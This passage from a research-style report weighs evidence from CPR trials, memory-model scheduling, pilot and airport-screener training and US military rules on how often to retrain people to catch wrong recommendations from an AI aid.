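| 12 months | 15% |

Monthly practice was clearly better than any other schedule. The differences among the other three could easily be chance, because with about 42 people in each group, the gap between 26% and 15% is only about 1.3 times its standard error. The monthly group also had far more practice in total and had presumably practised more recently before the final test. The trial therefore measures what a hospital gains from running more sessions, and provides little evidence about the best way to space a fixed number of them.

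Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, found no difference between three-month and six-month intervals and suggest that six months may be enough. Overall scores averaged 86% at the start and rose to 96% with the shorter interval and 95% with the longer one, so close to the maximum that a difference would be hard to detect. Scores for compression depth were lower, averaging 83% with three-month intervals and 75% with six-month ones, though the margins of error overlap.

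The two trials' results conflict less than they seem to. Anderson and colleagues counted only people who met a strict standard, while Silva and colleagues averaged everyone's scores, and a small drop in the average can push many people below a strict standard. An armed force would likewise need different retraining intervals depending on whether it wanted officers to catch 80% of errors on average or wanted nearly every officer to catch at least 80%.

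After decades of research on CPR, nobody has settled how often to repeat the training. *Emergency training in medical practices and resuscitation quality*, a German study from July 2026, notes that the best intervals have not been established. It adds that European guidelines recommend repeating the training every two years, while other researchers have proposed shorter intervals. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of CPR training for children's emergencies, found that the first refresher was scheduled anywhere from immediately after training to four months later.

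### Days apart first, then months

*Personalized Training Schedules for Retention and Sustainment of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills* (Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger trial that tested the spacing of both the original course and the refreshers. The 475 nursing students did four CPR sessions spaced 1, 7, 30 or 90 days apart. For a year after that, they had refreshers every three months, every six months, or on dates that a computer model chose for each student. Every session began with a test without feedback.

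Students whose first sessions were 1 or 7 days apart did better at the end of the course than students who trained at longer intervals. Three to six months later, the short-interval students on fixed refresher dates had lost that lead, while the longer-interval students performed about the same as before. The abstract says the longer-interval students did better by then, but the results section reports no significant difference between the two groups. After a year, the spacing of the first four sessions made no difference either.

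Oermann and colleagues therefore suggest holding the first sessions days apart and the later ones months apart. People then reach a good standard sooner, and the later refreshers seem to make up for the faster forgetting. The advice is plausible for reliance training too, since a new officer starts using the aid straight away and cannot wait a year to finish the course. It also fits the idea of widening the gaps over time. The eight-month phishing experiment may have supported that idea, but its abstract contradicts itself and has to be read charitably to give that result.

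At the end of the year, students who had refreshers every three months scored higher than those who had them every six months, by 0.36 SD for chest compressions and 0.53 SD for ventilation. The three-month group had also had twice as many refreshers. Only 225 of the 475 students completed the year, mostly because others had graduated and moved away.

### What people do in a refresher

A refresher can be repeating the task, being tested on it, or going over the steps without doing them. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, compared these in three experiments with 80 engineering students each. The students learned to start up a simulated wastewater plant in a two-hour session. A week later, three groups had a refresher of about half an hour and a control group had none. In the third week, all the students tried to start the plant again without help,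 and only the first attempt counted.

The practice group did four start-ups with the manual at hand. The test group did one start-up alone, without the manual, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them. The third group did "symbolic rehearsal", exercises such as ordering the steps of the procedure and finding errors in a list, without operating the plant. The table shows the average share of possible mistakes that students made at the final attempt.

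| Start-up procedure | Practice | Test | Symbolic rehearsal | No refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of steps | 26% | 39% | 42% | 53% |
| Last steps depend on a temperature reading | 35% | 60% | 60% | 67% |
| Two sequences at the same time | 35% | 48% | 43% | 64% |

Across all three experiments, practice led to significantly fewer mistakes than the test, and the test was no better than symbolic rehearsal. This is a little surprising because many studies with word lists and textbook material have found that testing helps people remember more than studying again. Frank and Kluge suggest that the benefit of testing is weaker for tasks that change while people perform them. The amount of practice may also explain why the practice group made fewer mistakes than the test group, since it did four start-ups and the test group did only one.

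Frank and Kluge nonetheless conclude that the test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time, although they describe each of the three refreshers as taking about 30 minutes. They single out the procedure that depended on a temperature reading. On that procedure, tested students produced somewhat more purified gas than students who had practised, but the difference was not significant, and the tested students made far more mistakes.

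That procedure is closest to the officer's job because the right action depends on reading the situation correctly. On that task, students who did symbolic rehearsal made nearly as many mistakes as those who had no refresher. A unit that sends its officers a list of the aid's known weaknesses every few months is doing something close to symbolic rehearsal. Having them judge real recommendations, with the reports open beside them, would probably work better. But the students were novices, and the final attempt came only a week after the refresher, so the ranking of the refresher methods could differ after several months.

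### The Predictive Performance Equation

The computer model in the nursing trial uses the Predictive Performance Equation, which researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed to date refreshers for each trainee. Walsh, Gluck and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Theoretic Adequacy and Applied Potential of Computational Models*, built it from parts of earlier memory models. It combines three regularities: people improve with practice, they forget with time, and they forget more slowly after spaced practice. In the version that Collins, Sense and colleagues (2022), in *Extending the Predictive Performance Equation to Account for Multivariate Performance*, set out, the main formula is

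M = (a + N)^c × T^(−d)

M is the strength of the skill at a given moment, N is the number of practice sessions so far, a accounts for what the trainee knew beforehand, and c is a constant, usually 0.1. If c is 0.1 and a is zero, doubling the number of sessions raises the learning part of the formula by only about 7%.

T is the average time since the sessions, weighted so that recent ones count more. A session that took place t days ago gets a weight proportional to t^(−x), where x is another constant. As T grows, M shrinks, at a speed that depends on the decay rate d:

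d = b + m × the average of 1 ÷ ln(gap + e)

Each gap is the time between one session and the next, ln is the natural logarithm, and e is about 2.718. A long gap makes the fraction small, which lowers d, so the trainee forgets more slowly. This is how the spacing effect enters the equation. Finally, an S-shaped curve turns M into a predicted score between 0 and 1:

predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp((τ − M) ÷ s))

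Here τ is the strength at which the trainee would score 50%, and s sets how steeply the score changes around that point.

Suppose two officers each do three sessions, one officer on successive days and the other at 30-day intervals. Both have the same made-up settings, with time in days: a = 0, c = 0.1, x = 0.6, b = 0.05, m = 0.3, τ = 0.4 and s = 0.15. For the officer who trained on successive days, each gap gives 1 ÷ ln(1 + 2.718) = 0.76, so d is 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.76 = 0.28. For the officer with 30-day gaps, d is 0.14.

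| Gap between sessions | Predicted score 1 day after the last | Predicted score 90 days after | Days until the score falls to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 98% | 37% | 11 |
| 30 days | 95% | 77% | 122 |

The officer who trained on successive days does slightly better on the final exam but needs a refresher within two weeks, so a trainer who judged the two schedules by that exam would choose the wrong one.

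### From past scores to the next date

In practice, a, b, m, τ and s are unknown and differ between trainees. The software looks for the values that bring the curve closest to the trainee's past scores. Collins and colleagues start with a plausible range for each value and use the scores to narrow it, which helps when there are few scores.

Very different combinations of parameter values can produce nearly the same curve. Collins, Sense and colleagues show in *Parameter Correlations in the Predictive Performance Equation* that estimates of b, for example, tend to be lower when estimates of m or τ are higher. The model can still predict scores well, but a trainer should not treat b as a measure of how forgetful an officer is.

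With the curve fitted, the software can date the next session. In the nursing trial, Oermann and colleagues set the minimum score for compressions at 75 out of 100 and used these rules:

- If the student's score had not yet settled above 75, the next session came 7 days later.
- If it had, the next session came on the day the equation predicted a fall to 75, but no later than six months ahead.
- After each session the software fitted the curve again with the new score and set a new date.
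- No student had more than 10 sessions in the year.

Students on these personal schedules averaged 3.28 sessions in the year, about 18% fewer than the three-month group's 4 but more than the six-month group's 2. About half needed only the minimum of two, and about 14% needed more than four. Their final compression scores matched those of the three-month group, were higher than those of the six-month group, and varied less than either group's.

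Some of the smaller spread is probably due to timing, because students who kept falling short returned every week, and so many of the weakest may have practised shortly before the final test. The benefit is real as long as the extra sessions continue, but it does not show that those students had begun to forget more slowly. The manikin's maker funded the trial, and some of the researchers hold patents on the scheduling software.

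### How well the equation predicts

Oermann and colleagues report how well students did on the personal schedules, but not how close the predicted scores were to the actual ones. In a 2022 paper, Collins and colleagues tested prediction directly, over a much shorter period. Thirty-eight people learned to match two-digit numbers with odd line drawings. The researchers fitted the equation to each person's answers from the first two days, then used it to predict accuracy 12 and 36 hours after practice. The equation predicted better than a well-known rival model on every practice schedule they compared. The accuracy data favoured the equation for about four in five people and the rival for the rest.

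The equation's better predictions than a rival's at 36 hours are weak evidence of how well it predicts six months ahead. In *Combining Cognitive and Machine Learning Models to Mine CPR Training Histories*, Sense, Krusmark and colleagues (2021) reused the nursing data to train machine-learning models to predict the equation's errors. Correcting for those errors improved the predictions only modestly. Either the equation already captures most of what can be learned about forgetting from the scores, or the scores are too noisy for any model to do much better.

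*Combining machine learning and cognitive models for adaptive phishing training* describes a way to choose which employees should get the next training email. This method is the closest thing to a model for scheduling training in judging when to override AI advice, but so far it has been run only on simulated employees.

Smith (2023), in *Leveraging Machine Learning and Cognitive Science to Enhance Knowledge Retention*, describes a flashcard app for US Air Force pararescue trainees that estimates when each trainee will forget each of 52 medical facts and schedules reviews accordingly. Of the 76 trainees who used it, 12 failed at least one performance assessment, compared with 7 of the 13 who never used it. But use was voluntary, so keener trainees may have been more likely to use the app. Smith also works for the company that makes it. Users who failed had spent more time on the app than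 those who passed, presumably because they were struggling. All but four users had stopped within 16 weeks, which suggests that a unit can't rely on officers to keep up voluntary refreshers.

### A worked refresher interval

No unit has the repeated scores on override discrimination that the equation needs, so for now a trainer has to work from averages. If skill fades in a straight line, then

refresher interval = (share of the gain the unit can afford to lose × gain from training) ÷ monthly loss

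Accuracy in motor skills falls by an average of 0.08 SD a month. At that rate, half of a training gain of about 1.04 SD is lost in 6.5 months. A unit that must keep three-quarters of the gain can lose 0.26 SD, so it retrains after 0.26 ÷ 0.08 = 3.25 months. A unit that needs only half can lose 0.52 SD and retrains after 6.5 months. For an officer whose d′ rose from 1.16 to 2.12, keeping three-quarters of the gain means staying above 1.88, and keeping half means staying above 1.64.

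The true rate for this skill could easily be double or half the average. Tatel's fitted line also starts with an early loss of 0.25 SD and a gain of 1.49 SD, which changes the answer.

| Monthly loss | Keep three-quarters, no early loss | Keep half, no early loss | Keep three-quarters, early loss included | Keep half, early loss included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 SD | 6.5 months | 13 months | 3.1 months | 12.4 months |
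| 0.08 SD | 3.25 months | 6.5 months | 1.5 months | 6.2 months |
| 0.16 SD | 1.6 months | 3.25 months | 0.8 months | 3.1 months |

The early loss barely changes the retraining interval for a unit that accepts keeping half the gain, but it shortens the interval by more than half for one that wants to keep three-quarters. The 1.5-month figure may be more accurate. Staff at the German surveying office had kept 48% of their gain in spotting phishing after four months. If they lost it at a steady rate, they were down to 75% at just under two months.

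These intervals are for the first refresher. If later sessions slow the forgetting, as the spacing effect suggests, the unit can lengthen the gaps between them. The calculation also uses averages, so when the average officer has kept three-quarters of the gain, many officers have kept less. It doesn't account for what officers learn from errors they catch at work, or for the slow rise in their threshold for overruling the AI.

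### Fixed dates or a test that triggers the refresher

Because the range in the table is so wide, a unit could give all its officers a short test every few months and retrain only those who score below a set level. This spares people who have kept the skill from unnecessary training and identifies those who lose it unusually fast. Testing works well for CPR, where a manikin measures each of 60 compressions and gives a usable score in about two minutes.

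Each of the officer's judgments is either right or wrong, so a short test provides much less information. Suppose the trainer wants to distinguish a freshly trained officer, who catches 80% of wrong recommendations and needlessly overrules 10% of right ones, from one who has lost half the gain in d′ and now catches 50% and overrules 5%. The trainer could count the wrong recommendations each officer catches and send anyone who catches fewer than about two-thirds to the refresher. Alternatively, the trainer could calculate d′ from equal numbers of wrong and right recommendations and send anyone who scores below 1.88.

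| Wrong recommendations in the test | By count: fresh officer sent needlessly | By count: faded officer missed | By d′: fresh officer sent needlessly | By d′: faded officer missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 17% | – | – |
| 20 | 9% | 6% | 31% | 33% |
| 40 | 2% | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| 80 | – | – | 17% | 19% |
| 160 | – | – | 9% | 11% |

(The d′ columns are approximate. The cut-offs for the count are 6, 13 and 26 caught or fewer.)

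With 20 wrong recommendations, simply counting the errors an officer catches already works fairly well, while d′ puts the officer in the wrong group nearly a third of the time. The count does better because the faded officer in this example has become both worse at discriminating and more reluctant to overrule, and both changes lower the number of errors caught. But a pass-or-fail count doesn't distinguish between the two changes. An officer with intact discrimination but a higher threshold for overruling, who catches 60% of errors, would fail the 20-error test three times out of four. The test also needs correct recommendations, with a limit on how many an officer may reject.

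A count from fewer than about 20 wrong recommendations doesn't mean much for one person, and calculating a useful d′ score takes well over 100 wrong recommendations and as many right ones. At two minutes a recommendation, 20 of each take 80 minutes, and 160 of each take more than ten hours. If the refresher lasts half an hour, as in the experiments by Frank and Kluge, retraining everyone on a fixed date takes less time than testing to find out who needs it. Testing first makes sense when the refresher is long or takes officers away from their posts.

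Testing a whole unit is much more efficient. If 20 officers each judge 20 wrong and 20 right recommendations, the errors in their individual scores largely cancel out. A trainer who compared the unit's average d′ with 1.88 would mistake a fresh unit for a faded one, or the reverse, only about 2% of the time. The trainer could set the first refresher date from the table of intervals, test the unit just before it, and move the next date forward or back according to how much of the gain is left. This would replace a forgetting rate borrowed from motor skills with one measured on the officers' own judgment, though it would not identify which officer forgets fastest.

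## Recurrent training in aviation, security screening and armed forces

Airlines, airports and armed forces mostly retrain people on fixed dates. A yearly interval reflects what an institution is used to and can afford, but doesn't prove that a year is right. If everyone retrains every year, nobody finds out what would have happened after six months or two years. These institutions are still worth studying because their experience shows what regular checks can miss, and because airports have used seeded errors in live work for years.

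### Intervals for airline pilots

The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US airlines, limits how long a captain can go without flying, training or taking a test. The limits in the table come from *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, and from copies of *§ 121.440* on the website CustomsMobile and *§ 121.441* on the website LegalFix.

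| What a captain must have done | Within the past |
|---|---|
| Three takeoffs and landings | 90 days |
| A proficiency check or an approved simulator course | 6 months |
| A proficiency check in the type of aircraft flown | 12 months |
| A line check | 12 months |

In a proficiency check, an examiner grades how the captain handles set manoeuvres and emergencies. In a line check, the captain flies a typical route with a check pilot on board. Under the training rule that CustomsMobile reproduces, captains also need recurrent flight training every six months, but a proficiency check can replace it.

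Research has influenced some flying rules. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment that trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying, and tested them four months later. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position. Casner and colleagues see this finding reflected in today's general rules, which let a pilot without passengers fly by sight after almost two years away from flying, but on instruments after no more than six months away. A shorter limit for the more mental task fits the evidence, but a single test at four months can't show that six months is the right limit.

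### What regular checks missed in 747 pilots

Casner and colleagues' own experiment tested pilots who flew constantly but left much of the work to automation, which is closer to the logistics officer's situation. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines spent about five hours in a simulator. They had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year and presumably had to pass regular checks to keep flying.

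The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, even though only 2 of the 16 practised with all the automation off at least sometimes. They had more trouble navigating without the flight computer, which normally tracks the route and sets up each step. Only one pilot flew the arrival, approach and missed approach (an abandoned landing) without a significant navigation error. The others could mostly still operate the old radio equipment, but they made serious mistakes because they failed to consult the chart, work out where the aircraft was, and decide what to do next.

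The researchers also secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, then made three instruments or sets of instruments give wrong readings. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

| Failure | Mentioned a problem | Cross-checked other instruments | Correctly diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
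| Heading indicator was off | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many did not follow up. All five who did not check another altimeter left their assigned altitude, and so did 7 of the 11 who did check. For those seven, checking a second source was not enough or came too late. Similarly, the officer might remark that a route looks odd, open the bridge report, and still send the convoy.

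Seven of the 16 pilots said that they at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's recurrent training. They did no better than the other nine on any of the three failures, though with groups this small, a real benefit could easily fail to show. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may practise only a few familiar failures. That would fit the Berlin experiments, where students learned to watch only for the kind of failure they had met. An officer who rehearses the same case of an old bridge report every six months could pass every check and still miss a wrong road time.

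Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often from the flight also made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues think that pilots may keep their mental skills by actively following what the automation does. But the correlation doesn't show that wandering thoughts caused the errors. The researchers also tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. They did not test how often pilots distrusted a working instrument, so the results provide no evidence about needless overrides.

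### Planted weapons in airport X-rays

Airport screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, so they get almost no practice at spotting one and no feedback on whether they would. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that merges a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. The idea is older than airport screening, and by the 1960s people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with the real ones for radar operators and factory inspectors.

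Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) that many countries require threat image projection. At many airports in the European Union, screeners who catch too few planted images must take remedial training and pass an image test before they return to work. The planted images thus give screeners practice and feedback, and also test whether they need retraining.

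The evidence that planted images improve detection of real weapons is mostly indirect. Riz à Porta and colleagues reason that feedback improves motivation and that motivation improves performance, but they did not compare screeners who saw planted images with screeners who didn't. Screeners at the airport they studied caught 88% of the planted images, but planted weapons may look different from real ones.

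Separate computer-based training has more direct support. In experiments at two airports, screeners who practised for about 20 minutes a week became much better at spotting weapons, especially homemade bombs, over three to six months. In another study, screeners were much better at recognising prohibited items after two years of such training. These results show that short, frequent sessions can build the skill, but not how long it would last if the sessions stopped, because the screeners kept practising.

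The planted images also have flaws that screeners can learn to recognise. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate a sample of 600 images. The screeners judged that 24% had visible faults, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% were unrealistic for other reasons, such as a gun lying in plain view on top of a small purse. At least one of these problems affected 34% of the images. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the system still serves its purpose because the other two-thirds looked realistic, but warn that screeners might start looking for the faults instead of weapons.

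Screeners can also raise their hit rate just by flagging more bags, so supervisors need to know the number of false alarms too. *Threat image projection system*, on Google Patents, describes software that counts both hits and false alarms.

### Planting errors in the officer's work

At 40 recommendations a week, an aid that errs once in 200 gives the officer an override opportunity about every 5 weeks, and a better aid that errs once in 2,000 gives one about every 50 weeks. To bring the better aid back to the old rate, trainers would have to plant

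40 × (1/200 − 1/2,000) = 0.18 errors a week

or about four every five months. The table shows what that and two higher rates would mean for an officer using the better aid.

| Planted errors a month | Average gap between override opportunities | Share of recommendations that are wrong | Time to collect 20 planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 weeks | 1 in 2,000 | – |
| 0.8 | 5 weeks | 1 in 200 | About 2 years |
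| 2 | 2 weeks | 1 in 83 | 10 months |
| 4 | 1 week | 1 in 42 | 5 months |

The old rate of one opportunity every five weeks is a starting point, but nobody has shown that it is enough to maintain the skill. Planted errors have two advantages over natural ones: the officer always learns the right answer, whereas many real errors go undiscovered, and trainers control the dates. If they plant one error on a random day of each month, no officer waits more than about two months for the next one.

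A missed planted weapon does no harm because the bag never contained it. A bad route is more dangerous, because the officer may pass it to a convoy. One way to prevent this would be the following procedure:

1. The software chooses a route that the convoy will not need for several hours and stores the aid's original recommendation.
2. The officer sees a wrong version, which carries a hidden mark.
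3. As soon as the officer accepts or overrules it, a message explains the error, and the original recommendation returns for a normal decision.
4. The system that sends orders to convoys blocks any route that still has the mark.

If the third step fails, the fourth makes the convoy wait. The fourth step works only if officers can't send a route any other way, for example by reading it over the phone before they click. A supervisor should have a list of the planted errors and be able to cancel them all in an emergency. The unit would also have to keep planted routes out of its records of real routes, or someone might later use them for planning.

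The planted errors should look like errors the aid would make. Trainers could give a copy of the aid an outdated bridge report so that it produces a bad route itself, without the kind of visible faults that screeners noticed. They should also vary the type of error, since practice with one type may not help with another.

### Objections to planted errors

Officers may learn to recognise planted errors. Suppose an officer whose judgment has faded catches half of the realistic planted errors, but a third of all planted errors look odd enough that the officer always catches them. The measured hit rate would be 67%, compared with the officer's true rate of 50%. Asking officers to name the error when they overrule a route would help, because an officer who rejects a route only because it looks planted often couldn't explain what is wrong with it.

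Planted errors could also increase needless overrides, and this objection is harder to answer. When real errors become rarer, an officer should need more doubt before overruling the aid. Suppose that handling a wrong route correctly matters 125 times as much as handling a right one correctly. For an officer with a d′ (sensitivity) of 2.12, the best criterion for overruling is then 0.22 when 1 recommendation in 200 is wrong, but about 1.31 when 1 in 2,000 is wrong. Planting enough errors to bring the rate back to 1 in 200 could keep the officer's criterion at 0.22, which is too low for the real error rate.

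| Criterion | Real errors caught | Good routes overruled | Needless overrides in 50 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 80% | 10% | About 200 |
| 1.31 | 40% | 1% | About 18 |

With the better aid, the officer meets on average one real error in those 50 weeks. The lower threshold therefore catches 0.4 more real errors but adds about 180 needless overrides, or about 450 for each extra error caught. That is too many if catching an error is worth 125 needless overrides. The officer's threshold might not shift this far, but in the field experiment with blood-cell images, showing people more cancerous cells among the feedback images led to more false alarms on the other images.

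Trainers can reduce the problem by giving feedback on needless overrides as well and by not punishing officers for missing a single planted error. They could also move the planted errors into a separate practice session, which should disturb daily decisions less. But officers in a practice session know to look for errors, so trainers would no longer learn whether officers check without a reminder.

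Lost trust in the aid may be less serious. In the Berlin spacecraft experiment, students' trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, and an officer sees that many good recommendations in half a week. Planted errors could still give officers a false idea of how often the aid fails, so the software should label each planted error once the officer has decided, and trainers should report real errors separately.

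Planting wrong recommendations in live work is also a slow way to assess one person. It takes about 20 of them to get a useful count, which would take ten months at two a month. At that rate, a unit of 20 officers would collect 40 in one month, enough for a rough estimate of the unit's hit rate.

### US military rules on cybersecurity training

Armed forces also have to decide how often to repeat courses that compete with other duties. In a memo of 30 September 2025, *Reduction of Mandatory Training Requirements to Restore Mission Focus*, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Department of War to link mandatory training directly to warfighting or else consolidate it, hold it less often or eliminate it. According to the military technology news site DefenseScoop, he told the services to "relax the mandatory frequency" of cybersecurity training. He did not specify a new interval, and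 different parts of the military chose different ones.

- The Army moved from annual training to once every five years for soldiers and civilian staff, in the U.S. Army's *Amendment to Army Policy on Cybersecurity and Privacy Training Frequency* (2026), dated 27 February.
- The Pentagon then chose three years for military personnel. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon eyes 3-year cyber training requirement, overriding new Army policy* quotes an Army spokesperson who promised to follow the Pentagon's guidance once it was final but did not confirm the three-year interval.
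- The Navy adopted the three-year interval on 31 August, in the U.S. Navy's *Modification to NAVADMIN 084/26* (2026). Sailors take the course when they first get network access and every three years after that. The Navy's civilian staff and contractors still take it every year, to comply with a federal information-security law.

A sailor may therefore take the same course every three years and a civilian in the same office every year, although there is no reason to think that civilians forget three times as fast. The Pentagon's chief information security officer defended the three-year cycle as a balance between security and readiness for war, but cited no measurements of forgetting.

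In DefenseScoop's *Commanders now responsible for cybersecurity training after Army cuts online course requirement* (2026), a senior official said the Army had found no difference in security outcomes between annual training and less burdensome ways of raising awareness. That is plausible, since the annual course in the San Diego health system also seemed to achieve little. But if a course teaches little, holding it less often will do little harm, so the Army's finding doesn't show how often to repeat a course that works, such as the German surveying office's tutorial.

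Researchers could learn more from the split in the Navy by sending the same simulated phishing emails to sailors and civilians over the next three years and comparing how each group's results change. Randomly assigning people to one-year and three-year training intervals would be better, because sailors and civilians differ in many other ways.

### Military AI training

Congress has added AI to cybersecurity training but has not required regular training in judging AI advice. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025), AGORA's database copy of part of the annual defense law, gives the Pentagon until 18 December 2026 to update its mandatory course to cover the cybersecurity problems that AI creates. The section does not set how often the training must be repeated or require a test. A sailor who took the old version in November 2026 might not see the new material until late 2029 unless the services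 order an earlier repeat.

The clearest AI requirement is in the U.S. Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026), which orders every active-duty and reserve Marine to take an online course of about 45 minutes by the end of 2026. New Marines must take it within a year of finishing entry-level training. The order describes this as a one-time requirement, not an annual one. The course introduces AI concepts and uses, and aims for awareness more than technical expertise. It is also meant to motivate Marines to keep experimenting with AI tools while taking account of the risks.

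The Marine Corps records who has completed the course, but the order doesn't mention a test of whether Marines can tell good AI advice from bad. The cybersecurity course includes questions on topics such as phishing, so it involves more than attendance. But meeting either requirement would not show a commander whether the logistics officer can still catch an outdated bridge report.

Many of these people will use AI far more often than they train with it. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, from the Air Force's Personnel Center, quotes Hegseth telling staff to use AI "every single day". The department offers free training for each of its AI tools. Daily use will probably teach people what the tools can do, but drivers who regularly used cruise control still forgot limits they had read about and never encountered.

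A proposed law could produce better evidence. In June 2026, Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026* (2026). It would require the Pentagon to start studying how AI affects military skills by August 2027. Researchers would have to:

- measure people's performance before they use AI
- track changes while they use it
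- test them when the AI is unavailable
- measure how long they take to recover lost skills.

The Pentagon would report the results of its long-term studies, including measured rates of skill loss, within three years of the bill becoming law.

Senator Kelly's office (2026) announced that the defense bill for fiscal year 2027 included the assessment of how AI affects skill retention. The bill was not yet law in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version the full House had passed with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version.

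The Senate bill would also have the Pentagon review when AI leads to over-reliance and misplaced confidence. But its required measurements focus on how well people perform with and without the AI. An officer who plans routes well without the aid might still accept its bad routes. To measure override discrimination, the researchers would also have to test people while the AI gives some wrong recommendations among the right ones.
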